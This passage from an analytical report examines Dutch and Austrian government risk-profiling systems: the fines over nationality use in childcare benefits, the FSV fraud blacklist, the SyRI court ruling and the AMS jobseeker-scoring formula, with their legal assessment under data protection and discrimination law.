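The report cites the European Court of Human Rights' rule that only "very weighty reasons" can justify a difference in treatment based on nationality. Oddly, the authority asked only for an ordinary objective justification for the model. The office failed even this easier test, but it remains unclear which standard an organisation with a better argument would have to meet.

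### The search for organised fraud

The third violation, which had less to do with the model, involved a team called CAF. The tax office set it up in 2013 to find "facilitators", people who organised larger-scale benefit fraud, for instance through a childminding agency. The team used nationality in several ways.

From July 2013 there was a standing order for a monthly count of applicants by nationality, so that staff could spot sudden increases. Nobody knows how long these counts continued. The employee concerned had deleted the queries, citing the GDPR, and only one spreadsheet survived, in a colleague's files.

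When a tip came in about a childcare organisation, tax office staff pulled the records of the parents who used it. From 2014 they listed the parents' nationalities in a table in an internal memo, the "quick-scan", because they believed that a group with the same background was more likely to be committing organised fraud. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 the tax office ran 213 such queries, and all of them included nationality because the standard form always did.

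In two cases in 2014, staff requested data on everyone of one nationality who had applied within a certain period. The searches returned 6,074 Ghanaians and 363 Bulgarians. According to the quick-scan on the Ghanaians, there was no connection between nationality and abuse, and location was a more likely explanation.

Fighting fraud is part of the office's public task, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found nothing in benefits law to suggest that nationality helps detect fraud, and no case in which it had demonstrably helped. The monthly counts were unnecessary because staff could have waited for a concrete lead. The office could not explain why it needed the tables, and the tax office admitted it had gone too far.

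The authority also found all three practices discriminatory. The monthly counts gave people a higher chance of being checked because their compatriots had been applying more often. The searches for Ghanaians and Bulgarians each singled out one nationality, so here the authority did demand very weighty reasons. It found none and called the processing extremely improper. Its reasoning on the quick-scans is less convincing. It compared the parents who appeared in a query with all other applicants, but those parents were in the query because of a tip about their childcare provider. Comparing groups that shared a nationality with mixed groups would have been better, since the shared nationality made staff suspicious.

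### Why the stricter rules did not apply

The authority concluded that none of this fell under Article 9, the rule on special category data, because nationality is a legal status that gives at most a hint of someone's ethnic origin. It would have treated nationality as ethnic data if the tax office had combined it with, for example, place of birth, or if the office had intended to distinguish people by ethnic origin or could have foreseen doing so. It found no sign of either. An employee had written about making an overview of applications by "ethnicity", but the tax office said this meant nationality. For the same reasons, the authority saw too little evidence of racial discrimination. This conclusion was cautious, given that the office had searched for all Ghanaian applicants and its quick-scan form had for a time contained a row called "culture". The tax office said that staff had never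 filled in that row, though a few older case descriptions contained such remarks.

Article 22 did not apply to the model either, because an employee looked at each selected application before the office decided. The authority did not discuss whether that employee could correct a bias without knowing why the model had selected the application.

### The fine of 2021

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November and announced in December, fined the minister of finance, as controller, a total of €2.75 million. This comprised €750,000 for keeping the dual nationalities, €1 million for the indicator and €1 million for the fraud searches.

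Under the fining policy of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a violation of this kind normally led to a fine of between €300,000 and €750,000. The authority started at the top of that range for all three violations. It then raised the fines for the indicator and the fraud searches to €1 million each, the top of the next category, because it considered €750,000 too low for discrimination by a public body. Discrimination therefore added €500,000, or about 18% of the total. The authority did not impose a separate fine for unfairness, because it was already punishing the same facts as unlawful processing. Each fine was far below the legal maximum.

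The authority also considered that most parents could not afford childcare without the benefit and so had no real choice about handing over their data. It took into account that the violations had lasted for years and affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million, and that the tax office had misled the investigators in 2017 and later missed deadlines. The minister accepted the findings and said that this should never have happened.

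### The fraud blacklist FSV

Four and a half months later the authority fined the minister again, over the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV), a list in which the tax office recorded proven and suspected fraud from November 2013 to February 2020. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) counted more than 540,000 entries about more than 270,000 people and businesses, including hundreds of minors. Staff consulted the list when assessing tax returns and benefit applications and when building risk models.

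An entry on the list could do lasting damage. The tax office recorded some people as fraudsters without a proper investigation. When an investigation did clear someone, staff often failed to record the result, so the suspicion remained. The tax office automatically refused some people on the list a payment plan for their debts. It did not tell people they were on the list, even when they asked to see their data.

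The authority found six violations and imposed fines of €3.7 million in total:

| Violation | What the tax office had done | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No lawful basis | Kept a huge collection of data that no law provided for precisely enough, and that it did not need | €1,000,000 |
| Purpose not specified | Collected data without first defining clearly what for | €750,000 |
| Inaccurate data | Left wrong and outdated suspicions uncorrected | €750,000 |
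| Storage for too long | Kept entries beyond its own time limits | €250,000 |
| Poor security | Let unauthorised staff see entries and export them | €500,000 |
| Data protection officer involved too late | Asked its own privacy supervisor for advice a year after finishing the impact assessment | €450,000 |

The undefined purpose has its own line in the table, but the authority mentioned it again when explaining why the list failed the necessity test. Nobody can judge whether a measure is proportionate without knowing what it is for, so an organisation cannot escape the necessity test by leaving its purpose open.

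None of the six violations concerned fairness, although the evidence of discrimination was in some ways more blatant than in the benefits case. Instructions to staff had listed Turkish, Moroccan and Eastern European nationality as reasons for a closer look. Other risk indicators were gifts to mosques, and high deductions for medicines by taxpayers whose surnames ended in "-ić". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called this processing discriminatory "and therefore improper", and saw no objective justification for it, but raised this only when explaining how serious the six violations were.

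### RAM and the systems still in use

Much later, the regulator learned of a third system, the *Risico Analyse Model* (RAM), which let tax officials select people and companies by almost any criterion and export the results to a spreadsheet. Staff had built it themselves and used it from 1998 to May 2018. The law then required them to report it to the regulator, but they never did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 9 juli 2025 met kenmerk 2025-002145* (2025) relied on an investigation by the accountancy firm KPMG and estimated that officials had made about half a million selections in those 20 years.

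RAM routinely counted how many people of particular nationalities lived at an address. Officials also used it to study nationalities they assumed were more likely to break the rules. KPMG found 14 spreadsheets in which they had selected Bulgarians, Romanians, Afghans or Albanians. Other selections used postcodes. The authority concluded that officials had distinguished between people, that no objective justification for this was known "to date", and that RAM had therefore been used to discriminate.

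This reasoning is shorter than in 2020, when the authority asked whether the distinction disadvantaged anyone. In the case of RAM, the authority thought financial consequences were almost certain, but it could not say what had happened to the people in the spreadsheets because the tax office had kept no proper record. It went straight from the distinction to the missing justification. That is defensible if the controller bears the burden of proof, since an organisation that sorts people by nationality for 20 years should be able to explain why. It also leaves the conclusion provisional, because a good reason might still come to light.

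The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2025), the junior minister responsible for the tax office, agreed that RAM had broken the privacy rules in force at the time but considered it too early to draw conclusions about discrimination. The tax office first wanted to find out whether it had selected the people in the 14 spreadsheets on objective grounds relevant to tax. The junior minister also stressed that discriminatory processing does not mean that a taxpayer suffered any consequences. The authority imposed no penalty, because the violations were more than seven years old.

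The authority could do more about the systems in use. It examined six that resembled RAM and found that staff could not make their own risk selections in any of them. Two of them, Informatiesjabloon and KTA, still posed such a high risk that the authority wanted them shut down as soon as possible. It required the tax office to submit a plan by 15 October 2025 and agree the end dates with it, rather than ordering an immediate stop, which would have disrupted tax collection too much. Meanwhile, the tax office was cutting the number of employees with access to KTA from 22,000 to 13,000. The supervision extended into 2026, and a third system, Gruff, was due to close that September.

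### Does "fair" mean "non-discriminatory"?

The Dutch authority treated it as obvious that discriminatory processing is unfair, but legal scholars do not all agree. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, made the best-known case for the authority's view in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018). His starting point is that discrimination is hard to prove without access to the data or the model. If unjustified discrimination counts as unfair processing under Article 5, the GDPR's access rights, impact assessments, audits and fines can all be used against it.

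Recital 71, Article 1 and the Charter give this reading some support. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines on data protection by design that fair processing must not discriminate unlawfully.

Other lawyers object that a recital cannot make up for the lack of an express ban in the articles. For a long time, "fair" mainly meant being open with people. In its 2015 *Bara* ruling, for example, the CJEU held that fairness requires public bodies to tell people when they pass on their data. A regulator that used the word "fair" to enforce a general ban would also close gaps that the EU's equality directives deliberately leave. It would do so for every company that uses personal data, without a vote by any legislature. And a company that faces a large fine should be able to tell beforehand which groups it must compare and how large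 a difference is too large.

The objection about legal certainty is hard to answer. Hacker proposes borrowing the tests of discrimination law. A company can use them to work out how to argue about justification, but not to determine which characteristics count where the directives don't address the question.

The Dutch decisions give Hacker's case practical support. Acting on a tip, the regulator entered the building, discovered it had been misled and obtained the scorecards, which no refused parent could have done. It then applied a recognisable discrimination test, put the burden of proof on the controller and raised the fines because of the result. It was able to apply this test to nationality, which EU equality law covers poorly.

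The data protection authority's findings are less useful as precedents. In the benefits case, every use of data that the authority called unfair had already failed the necessity test, largely for the same reasons. In the FSV case, the authority left fairness out of the list of violations. For RAM, it relied on older Dutch laws, which required processing to be "in accordance with the law", so it did not need the word "fair". The minister never contested the authority's reading in the benefits case. The controller was also a public body, which the constitution and human rights treaties bind directly. A private lender could argue that those rules do not apply to it in the same way.

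A real test of the data protection principles would need a model that uses only necessary variables and still disadvantages one group without justification. The risk model might have provided one, since some of its several dozen indicators besides nationality may have acted as proxies for foreign origin. The authority examined the explicit nationality variable and did not publish any comparison of the model's results with and without it.

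### What the families received

The office had already stopped the practices before the fines. It removed the indicator in 2018, ended the nationality queries in 2019 and deleted the last dual nationalities in June 2020. The investigation probably had more effect than the fines, at least on the deletion, which began in the summer after the inspectors' first visit.

The families received nothing from the fines. The minister of finance owed the money to the state, and the state's own agency was to collect it. A GDPR fine does not compensate anyone or cancel a demand for repayment. Parents who want damages for misuse of their data must claim them separately, and the decision is useful to them mainly as evidence. In it, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens stated that the unnecessary use of nationality had increased applicants' risk of being wrongly labelled as fraudsters, and that many had spent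 years in serious financial trouble. Compensation came from a separate government scheme, which promised wronged parents at least €30,000.

People on the FSV list had to wait longer. When the authority decided on that fine in April 2022, about 200,000 of them had received a letter saying they had been on the list, and only about half of those had learned why. A compensation scheme was still being prepared.

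Taxpayers whom officials selected through RAM may have a more direct remedy. The Dutch State Secretary for Finance acknowledged that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the tax office can reverse the consequences of a discriminatory selection. But this helps only taxpayers who can be traced, and among roughly half a million selections, KPMG had found 14 spreadsheets that selected by nationality.

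## The Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI and the limits on reusing data

The Dutch benefits office broke the law by using nationality data it did not need. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "risk indication system") raised the harder question of whether the government could reuse records that public bodies mostly had good reasons to hold. The government linked these records to select people for fraud checks, and did this only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the system on human rights grounds. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, but one reason for its ruling was that nobody outside the government could check whether it did.

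### Linking files before there was a law

By then, Dutch agencies had been linking files for years. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they compared the water use of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with what officials knew about their households. Someone who uses almost no water may live elsewhere, and someone who uses a lot may have an undeclared partner. The data protection authority objected that neither a suspicion of fraud nor a proper risk analysis justified the comparison. The Central Appeals Tribunal, which hears social security cases, disagreed in 2010 and accepted water data as necessary for carrying out the social assistance act.

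In 2006 the authority had proposed a compromise known as "select before you collect", under which officials could link files if they already had a well-founded risk profile showing what to look for. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, shows that no such profiles existed yet, so investigators linked files to develop them. In this project, called Black Box, they tested whether being a first-, second- or third-generation immigrant predicted welfare fraud. An interim report in 2009 concluded that ethnic origin helped predict two kinds of fraud, but the final report concluded that the profiles had no statistical value. As far as the inquiry could tell, nobody used them.

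The Black Box software continued in use under the name SARI, in which the A stood for "anonymous". Officials used it 17 times between 2011 and 2014 without a legal basis. A 2013 act, which both houses of parliament passed without debate, provided that legal basis. The word "anonymous" was dropped from the name after advice from the Council of State, which reviews bills, because the system only replaced names with reversible codes.

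### How SyRI worked

The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) explains that two or more public bodies formed a partnership for a project and asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for them. The partners could include municipalities, the tax administration, the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate.

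The system could draw on 17 categories of data. They covered:

- identity, housing, property, vehicles and other possessions;
- work, tax, pensions, debts and business activities;
- benefits, allowances, grounds for exclusion from benefits, and education funding;
- fines, permits and a person's record of complying with the law;
- duties to take an integration course or prepare for a return to work;
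- whether the person had health insurance.

The decree behind SyRI defined most categories of data by what the data could prove. "Housing data", for example, meant any data that could establish where someone actually lived, presumably including water meter readings.

A separate agency, the Inlichtingenbureau, combined the files and replaced names, citizen numbers and addresses with codes. Its software compared the coded records with a risk model and marked potential hits. The agency then restored the identities of the people marked and sent their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who checked for false positives. For each person who remained, the minister issued a risk report, a notice that the person was worth investigating. The partners could use the report for up to 20 months, and the police and prosecutors could request it. The report stayed in a register for up to two years.

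The pseudonymisation protected people the model did not flag, because the analysts never received their names and the agency had to destroy its files within four weeks. It did not affect who was flagged, because the model gave a coded record the same score as a named one.

The minister had to announce each project in the government gazette, but no one had to tell residents individually that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. Residents could find out about a report only by asking.

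### The secret indicators

The risk model gave points for each indicator that a person met, with more points for situations that were unlikely to have an innocent explanation. A total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit. The state refused to disclose the indicators in court because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. It released documents about the models in 2023, after a freedom of information request, and the Tweede Kamer inquiry reprinted the 50 indicators of the 2018 neighbourhood model. Some examples:

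| Indicator | Maximum points | What officials suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Claims housing benefit for more than one address | 100 | At least one claim is wrong |
| On social assistance for five years or more without using certain extra payments | 100 | Hidden income, or severe poverty |
| Single claimant who uses less than 12 m³ of water a year | 50 | Lives elsewhere |
| Brother and sister over 30 registered at the same address | 50 | One of them lives elsewhere |
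| More than four different surnames in one home | 20 | Some of them do not live there |
| Pays tax on three or more dogs | 20 | Extra income |

The first indicator is a sign of something that is almost certainly wrong. The second adds just as many points for someone who has asked the state for less help than they could have had, and officials acknowledged in their note that this person might simply be very poor.

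None of the 50 indicators mentions nationality or ethnic origin, but several could still act as proxies. Households with many surnames, or with adult siblings living together, may be more common among migrants or people who cannot afford their own home, but the list alone does not show how often each group scored points.

The government launched five SyRI projects under the new law, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. According to the inquiry, none of them produced a signal worth investigating or led to enforcement.

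### Why linked records expose people on benefits

About 35 of the 50 indicators could apply only to someone who received a benefit, an allowance or a state pension. This is partly to be expected in a system for finding benefit fraud, but it also meant that people on benefits could look suspicious in many more ways. They have to report their income, household and address to several agencies, and every extra record can contradict another. The contradiction may have an innocent cause, such as a move that one agency has not yet processed or a long trip during which nobody used the water.

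Suppose each comparison between two records has a 1% chance of turning up an innocent discrepancy, and that the comparisons are independent. For an employee whose records allow five comparisons, the chance of at least one discrepancy is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. For a benefit claimant whose records allow 30, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The claimant is about five times as likely to show a discrepancy because the state holds more of her data, even though both people are equally honest and their records are equally reliable. These numbers are invented, and in SyRI a single discrepancy was not always enough to pass the threshold.

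The choice of neighbourhoods added to this. Rob Krug told the parliamentary inquiry that a project usually began when a municipality's social services thought a neighbourhood had a very high share of claimants, many of them lax about the rules. If officials check 1,000 claimants in one district and none in another, all the fraud they find will be in the first, even if the true rates are the same. The findings can then appear to justify the next project there. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the court of threats to human rights "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law.

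Linking data can also carry one agency's bias into another agency's system. In January 2018, the officials responsible for SyRI agreed with the benefits office to add two indicators based on the office's internal risk scores for housing and childcare benefit. At that time, the childcare model still gave foreign applicants a higher score. An analyst using SyRI would have seen the risk score but not the applicant's nationality. The two indicators are not in the April 2018 list, so they may never have been used. However, the inquiry also found that the benefits office shared data on people its model rated high-risk with partnerships outside the tax office, including the one behind the neighbourhood projects.

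### What the court decided

A coalition of civil society groups and two well-known writers sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The court ruled the writers' claims inadmissible because neither could show a concrete connection between their own life and the data in SyRI. Hardly anyone could have shown this, given how little the state told people. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest.

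The court assessed the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference is provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim, such as the country's economic wellbeing. To be necessary, the interference must be proportionate, with a fair balance between the aim and the harm to privacy.

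The court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, and that the government should use new technology for it. It also rejected the argument that the state first had to prove that SyRI was effective. It did not decide whether the law was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis, because the law failed on proportionality anyway.

The court assessed proportionality using the principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation from the GDPR and the EU Charter. It did not decide whether SyRI breached any specific article of the GDPR. It also left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, but held that a report significantly affected the person's private life even if no investigation followed.

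Transparency was the most important principle. The legislation did not set out which facts could raise someone's risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The state called SyRI a "simple decision tree" and denied that it used self-learning software. The court accepted that there was no sign of such software at the time, but noted that the law allowed it. Without access to the model, the judges could not verify the state's description, and someone named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it.

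### A risk of discrimination, and no way to check it

The coalition argued that SyRI discriminated against and stigmatised residents of poor districts. At the hearing, the state confirmed that it had used the system only in "problem districts". The Hague District Court said this did not necessarily make SyRI disproportionate. But it saw a risk that the system would inadvertently make "links based on bias", for instance bias relating to lower social status or an immigrant background, because SyRI relied on risk profiles and could process so much data, including special category data.

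The court then asked whether the safeguards sufficiently neutralised that risk, and concluded that it could not tell. The analysts' check for false positives was not enough, since how they made the final selection was secret too. The court found that safeguards were missing, but it did not compare groups, identify anyone who had suffered a disadvantage or rule that SyRI had discriminated, directly or indirectly. Later summaries sometimes use stronger wording than the judgment. The parliamentary inquiry, for example, attributed to the court a "real risk" of indirect discrimination.

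The finding was still useful to the coalition. For a discrimination claim, the coalition would have needed initial evidence of unequal treatment, which only the state held. Here the state had to show that its interference with private life was proportionate, so its secrecy counted against it. The court refused to order disclosure of the risk models and referred the coalition to a separate administrative procedure, so the coalition won the case without learning whether its main suspicion was right.

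### How much purpose limitation contributed

Purpose limitation restricts the reuse of personal data, but the GDPR's compatibility test does not apply where a suitable law permits the reuse. Without such a law, using water meter readings to detect fraud would probably fail the test. Water companies collect the readings to bill customers, which has little connection with fraud detection. Customers do not expect the readings to end up in a fraud model, and the consequences can be serious.

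The SyRI legislation was meant to be such a law. Its stated purpose was to prevent and combat the unlawful use of public money in social security and income-dependent schemes, tax and social security fraud, and breaches of labour law. This covers much of the financial dealings between residents and the state. Yet the court found the purpose specific enough, accepted the large number of bodies that could take part, and found no breach of purpose limitation on this point.

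The amount of data and the lack of independent control changed the result. The court wrote that it was "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process. Each partner assessed only whether its own files were necessary. A municipality could conclude that a project needed its housing records, and the tax administration could conclude that it needed the tax records, but nobody independent examined the combination before the minister approved it. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The state had carried out one impact assessment for the legislation, before the GDPR applied, and could not explain why it had not done one for each project when there were only five.

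Purpose limitation helped to defeat SyRI only as part of a wider review of proportionality. On its own, it mainly required parliament to state a purpose, and parliament can state a broad one. Private companies can also state broad purposes, but they can't pass laws exempting themselves from the compatibility test.

A written purpose has some effect inside an administration. When officials revised the neighbourhood model in 2018, they removed 36 indicators, some of them because they did not fit SyRI's purpose. But they did this in secret, after SyRI projects had begun, and nobody outside could judge whether they had removed enough. Biega and Finck reject the argument, made by some lawyers, that purpose limitation will have to be abandoned because big data depends on reuse. They blame some of the principle's difficulties on weak enforcement. The SyRI case partly supports them, because the court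 could apply the principle once it looked at the data and the safeguards together.

The court objected that SyRI offered neither insight into the model nor safeguards to make up for this, and that there was no independent review beforehand. A proportionality review of this kind has limits, because a government could fix these faults and still link the same 17 categories of data in the same neighbourhoods. If people on benefits still came under suspicion more often, their lawyers would at least have the evidence to argue about it.

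### After the judgment

The court declared that the provisions on SyRI were not binding on the winning organisations and the people whose interests they represented. The state did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning, and a district court's judgment does not bind other courts. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* nevertheless predicted that the judgment would have influence far beyond the Netherlands.

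The ruling's direct effect was narrower. The court left in place the separate provision that lets the same public bodies share data to fight fraud, and refused to order the destruction of all the data collected for SyRI. It also did not rule on neighbourhood projects that used other methods. The inquiry found that municipalities in those projects could choose their own indicators, including ones with no statistical basis, whereas SyRI at least had a fixed set.

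Parliament has since approved a broader framework for sharing data, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS) (Staatsblad, *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2024). The Act, which took effect on 1 March 2025, permits joint processing for a purpose of "weighty general interest" and adds privacy safeguards. The government wanted it because existing sector laws were fragmented and left partners unsure what they could share. VRNHN (2025), a regional safety organisation, told its partners that this uncertainty was now over.

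According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the WGS covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets and people with complex problems involving both care and safety. The partnership that used SyRI is not one of them, and the WGS did not bring SyRI back. But it uses the same technique of giving several bodies a common statutory purpose and letting them combine their files for it.

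Opponents saw the resemblance to SyRI. Computable reported that the FNV and the national council of benefit claimants, which had both taken part in the SyRI case, feared new benefits scandals, and the data protection authority resisted several drafts. According to the same report, people would be notified when the organisations exchanged their data, which had never happened under SyRI.

The list of partnerships can also grow. Under a bill described in Staatscourant (2023), the minister could admit new ones by a faster route, but only in urgent situations. An amending act of June 2024, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), gave parliament a say in such decisions. On 20 November 2026 the government sent parliament a first review, by the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, of how the WGS was working. The accompanying letter, in 1848.nl's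 *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026), still listed the original four partnerships.

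## Austria's algorithm for sorting jobseekers

The Dutch state kept SyRI's indicators secret, so the judges in The Hague could not check the system for bias. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), did release a formula in October 2018. It lowered a jobseeker's score for being a woman, over 50 or in poor health. The dispute lasted almost seven years, but no court ruled on whether those deductions were discriminatory. The data protection authority and AMS argued about whether a statute permitted the profiling and whether AMS's counsellors or the score determined the decisions.

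### Three groups of jobseekers

From 2016 AMS developed a system called AMAS to help its counsellors judge a person's chances of finding work. It began a pilot in late 2018 and planned to make the system compulsory on 1 January 2021. AMAS sorted jobseekers into three groups:

- high chances: a probability above 66% of working at least 90 days in the next seven months;
- low chances: a probability below 25% of working at least 180 days in the next two years;
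- middling chances: everyone else.

Only jobs without a subsidy counted.

The service's chairman explained the consequences to Austria's equal treatment ombud in AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019). People with high chances would get little counselling and no long courses, which AMS thought would only prolong their unemployment. People with low chances could go to outside advisers, who would give them at least twice as much attention as AMS's own counsellors. In a short explanation for clients, AMS added that this would free up time for the middle group. Most training spending was also to go to that group.

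Accounts differ on how much the low group would have lost. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, expected this group to receive less support than the middle group. PPC Land, in its article on the 2025 ruling, *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, reported that these jobseekers had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

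### The published formula

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published the version for the short-term chance at the start of a person's unemployment. It adds up a fixed number for each characteristic and converts the total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

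The starting point is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling. He is healthy, has no care duties and works in services in the most favourable type of region. He has worked for at least three quarters of the past four years and was never registered as unemployed in that time. His total is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52%. For everyone else, the formula adds or subtracts the following:

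| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30–49 / 50 or over | −0.13 / −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country / of a non-EU country | +0.16 / −0.05 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school / higher school certificate or degree | +0.28 / +0.01 |
| Production job | +0.17 |
| Region of type 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | −0.34 / −0.18 / −0.83 / −0.82 |
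| Worked less than three quarters of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Registered as unemployed in one / two / at least three of those years | +0.65 / +1.19 / +1.98 |
| At least one of those spells lasted 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Earlier AMS help: general support / training / subsidised job | −0.57 / −0.21 / −0.43 |

The deduction for women caused most of the controversy, although the one for people over 50 is five times as large and halves the odds of success. Repeated unemployment raises the score, perhaps because seasonal workers lose their jobs every year and soon find new ones. Earlier AMS training lowers it, but this may be because AMS sent people who were already struggling, and doesn't prove that the courses did harm.

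This formula was one of 96. AMS had a separate version for each combination of the two time horizons, 12 points in a spell of unemployment and four populations: people with a complete four-year record, young people, people with a "migration background" and people with other gaps in their record. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) notes that the regression is only a representation of the sorting procedure AMS actually used, so a calculation with these coefficients may not match the official score exactly.

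### Two jobseekers with the same record

Take a 40-year-old Austrian man who has completed an apprenticeship and works in services in a favourable region. He has mostly been in work, apart from one short spell of unemployment. His total is

0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90

which gives a chance of 71% and puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record who looks after a child has a total of

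0.90 − 0.14 − 0.15 = 0.61

or 65%, which puts her in the middle group. Without the child she would reach 0.76, or 68%, and stay in the high group with him.

In this case, the deductions help the woman, because the middle group gets more support. The man has to manage largely on his own, as would a single father, who would still score 71% because AMS had found that care duties affected only women's chances. Sex alone can also decide the group. For a 28-year-old with compulsory schooling and one short spell of unemployment, the formula gives a man 68% and a woman 65%.

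At the lower threshold, a deduction can harm jobseekers by denying them access to the most expensive training. The 2018 document does not contain the long-term coefficients needed to work out an example.

The overall figures show the same pattern. Among people with complete records at the start of their unemployment, Holl and colleagues put 39% of men's cases in the high group, 58% in the middle and 3% in the low group. For women, the shares were 21%, 74% and 5%. People with fragmented records did far worse. In Vienna, 29% of their cases were in the low group from the start and almost none were in the high group.

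### Is it legitimate to score existing disadvantage?

The chairman told the ombud that the model did not create these differences. A negative coefficient reflected the fact that, other things being equal, fewer women or older people had found work. The model also gave women extra points after long unemployment, because by then their chances were better than men's. He argued that citizenship was not even an indirect sign of ethnic origin, since the model distinguished only Austria, the rest of the EU and everywhere else. According to Allhutter and colleagues, AMS said the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

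AMS also argued that a realistic score can direct help to people who face discrimination. If it had left sex out, the formula would have overestimated many women's chances and moved some of them into the group with the least support. AMS promised to keep its special programmes for women and the money set aside for older people. It conceded that low scores might exclude some people from particular subsidies or courses, but considered any resulting indirect discrimination justified. The employment service act requires AMS to promote equal opportunity and to spend its money effectively, and the model was supposed to reconcile the two.

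This defence works better for women than for older people or refugees. Women were over-represented in the middle group, while older people and refugees were over-represented in the low group, where a jobseeker's score could count against offering them expensive training.

AMS's rule also assumes that training helps people with middling chances of finding work the most. But the model predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from a course. In an invented example, a course raises one person's chance from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%. AMS's rule favours the second person, although the course helps the first three times as much. *Algorithmic Profiling*, a study published by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, tested the assumption and found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with middling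 ones. Moving money from the low group to the middle group did not bring the expected gains in efficiency. These findings weaken AMS's justification for any indirect discrimination.

Allhutter and colleagues also object that the model can reinforce its own predictions. If AMS gives someone less help because of a low score, that person may stay unemployed for longer and appear to confirm the prediction. AMS then updates the model with the result, and the next person with the same characteristics scores lower. Policies that reserve money for disadvantaged groups can dampen this effect, but AMS had recently lost its rule on equal funding for women and men. Allhutter and colleagues also consider the categories crude. The formula treats all women alike, although employers in some sectors prefer women, and it divides all occupations into production and services. AMS was allowed to collect data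 on how employers recruit, but the model used none of it, so it recorded disadvantage only as a characteristic of the jobseeker.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Holl and colleagues reported that 80% of the cases in the high group turned out as predicted, for men and women alike. That group held 32% of about 440,000 cases, so in some 28,000 cases someone marked as needing little help did not find enough work. Achterhold and colleagues applied the published model to young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30% of them. It tended to put women in the high group by mistake, so they would have lost support because the model overestimated their chances. Critics had expected the deduction to make it underestimate women's chances. AMS planned to put people under 25 in the middle group whatever their score, which would have prevented some of these errors. Most of the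 statistical corrections Achterhold and colleagues tried made the model fairer with only a modest loss of accuracy.

### From the ban to the last ruling

The data protection authority opened an investigation in March 2020 and banned the system that August, with effect from 1 January 2021, unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The case then went back and forth between two courts:

| Date | Decision | Did a statute permit the profiling? | Who decided about jobseekers? |
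|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2020 | Authority bans the system | No | Possibly the score alone |
| 18 December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court lifts the ban | Yes | The counsellors |
| 21 December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court annuls that ruling | Yes | The lower court must look again |
| 1 September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court lifts the ban again | Yes | The counsellors |

VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that by the time AMS won in court, it had had to delete all the data and the project was over.

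### Did a statute permit the profiling?

The authority accepted that AMS had a public task, but thought the employment service act was too vague to cover AMAS. The sections AMS relied on set out its aims and did not mention profiling. The authority argued that the law had to refer to scores expressly, because a score adds new information about a person to the data already on file. Austria's constitutional rule on data protection does require an explicit law when a state authority interferes with someone's data.

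The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) rejected this argument in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), holding that the constitutional rule covers only the exercise of official power. Advising jobseekers is a service, because the support plan imposes no penalties and gives nobody a legal right to the courses it lists. This is an odd result for jobseekers, because the state needed a less explicit law to profile them for support when they had no right to it.

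The remaining legal basis was the GDPR's provision for public tasks. The court held that the law behind it must describe the task clearly but need not describe each kind of processing. The employment service act lists the types of data AMS may use and allows it to use them only where they are essential to its tasks. A jobseeker could therefore foresee that AMS would use this data to assess people's chances of finding work. The court applied the same standard to health data, except that the task must also serve a substantial public interest.

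This requirement was far easier to meet than the proportionality test that SyRI failed, because the processing only had to be covered by a law, and a general law was enough.

### Who decided, the counsellor or the score?

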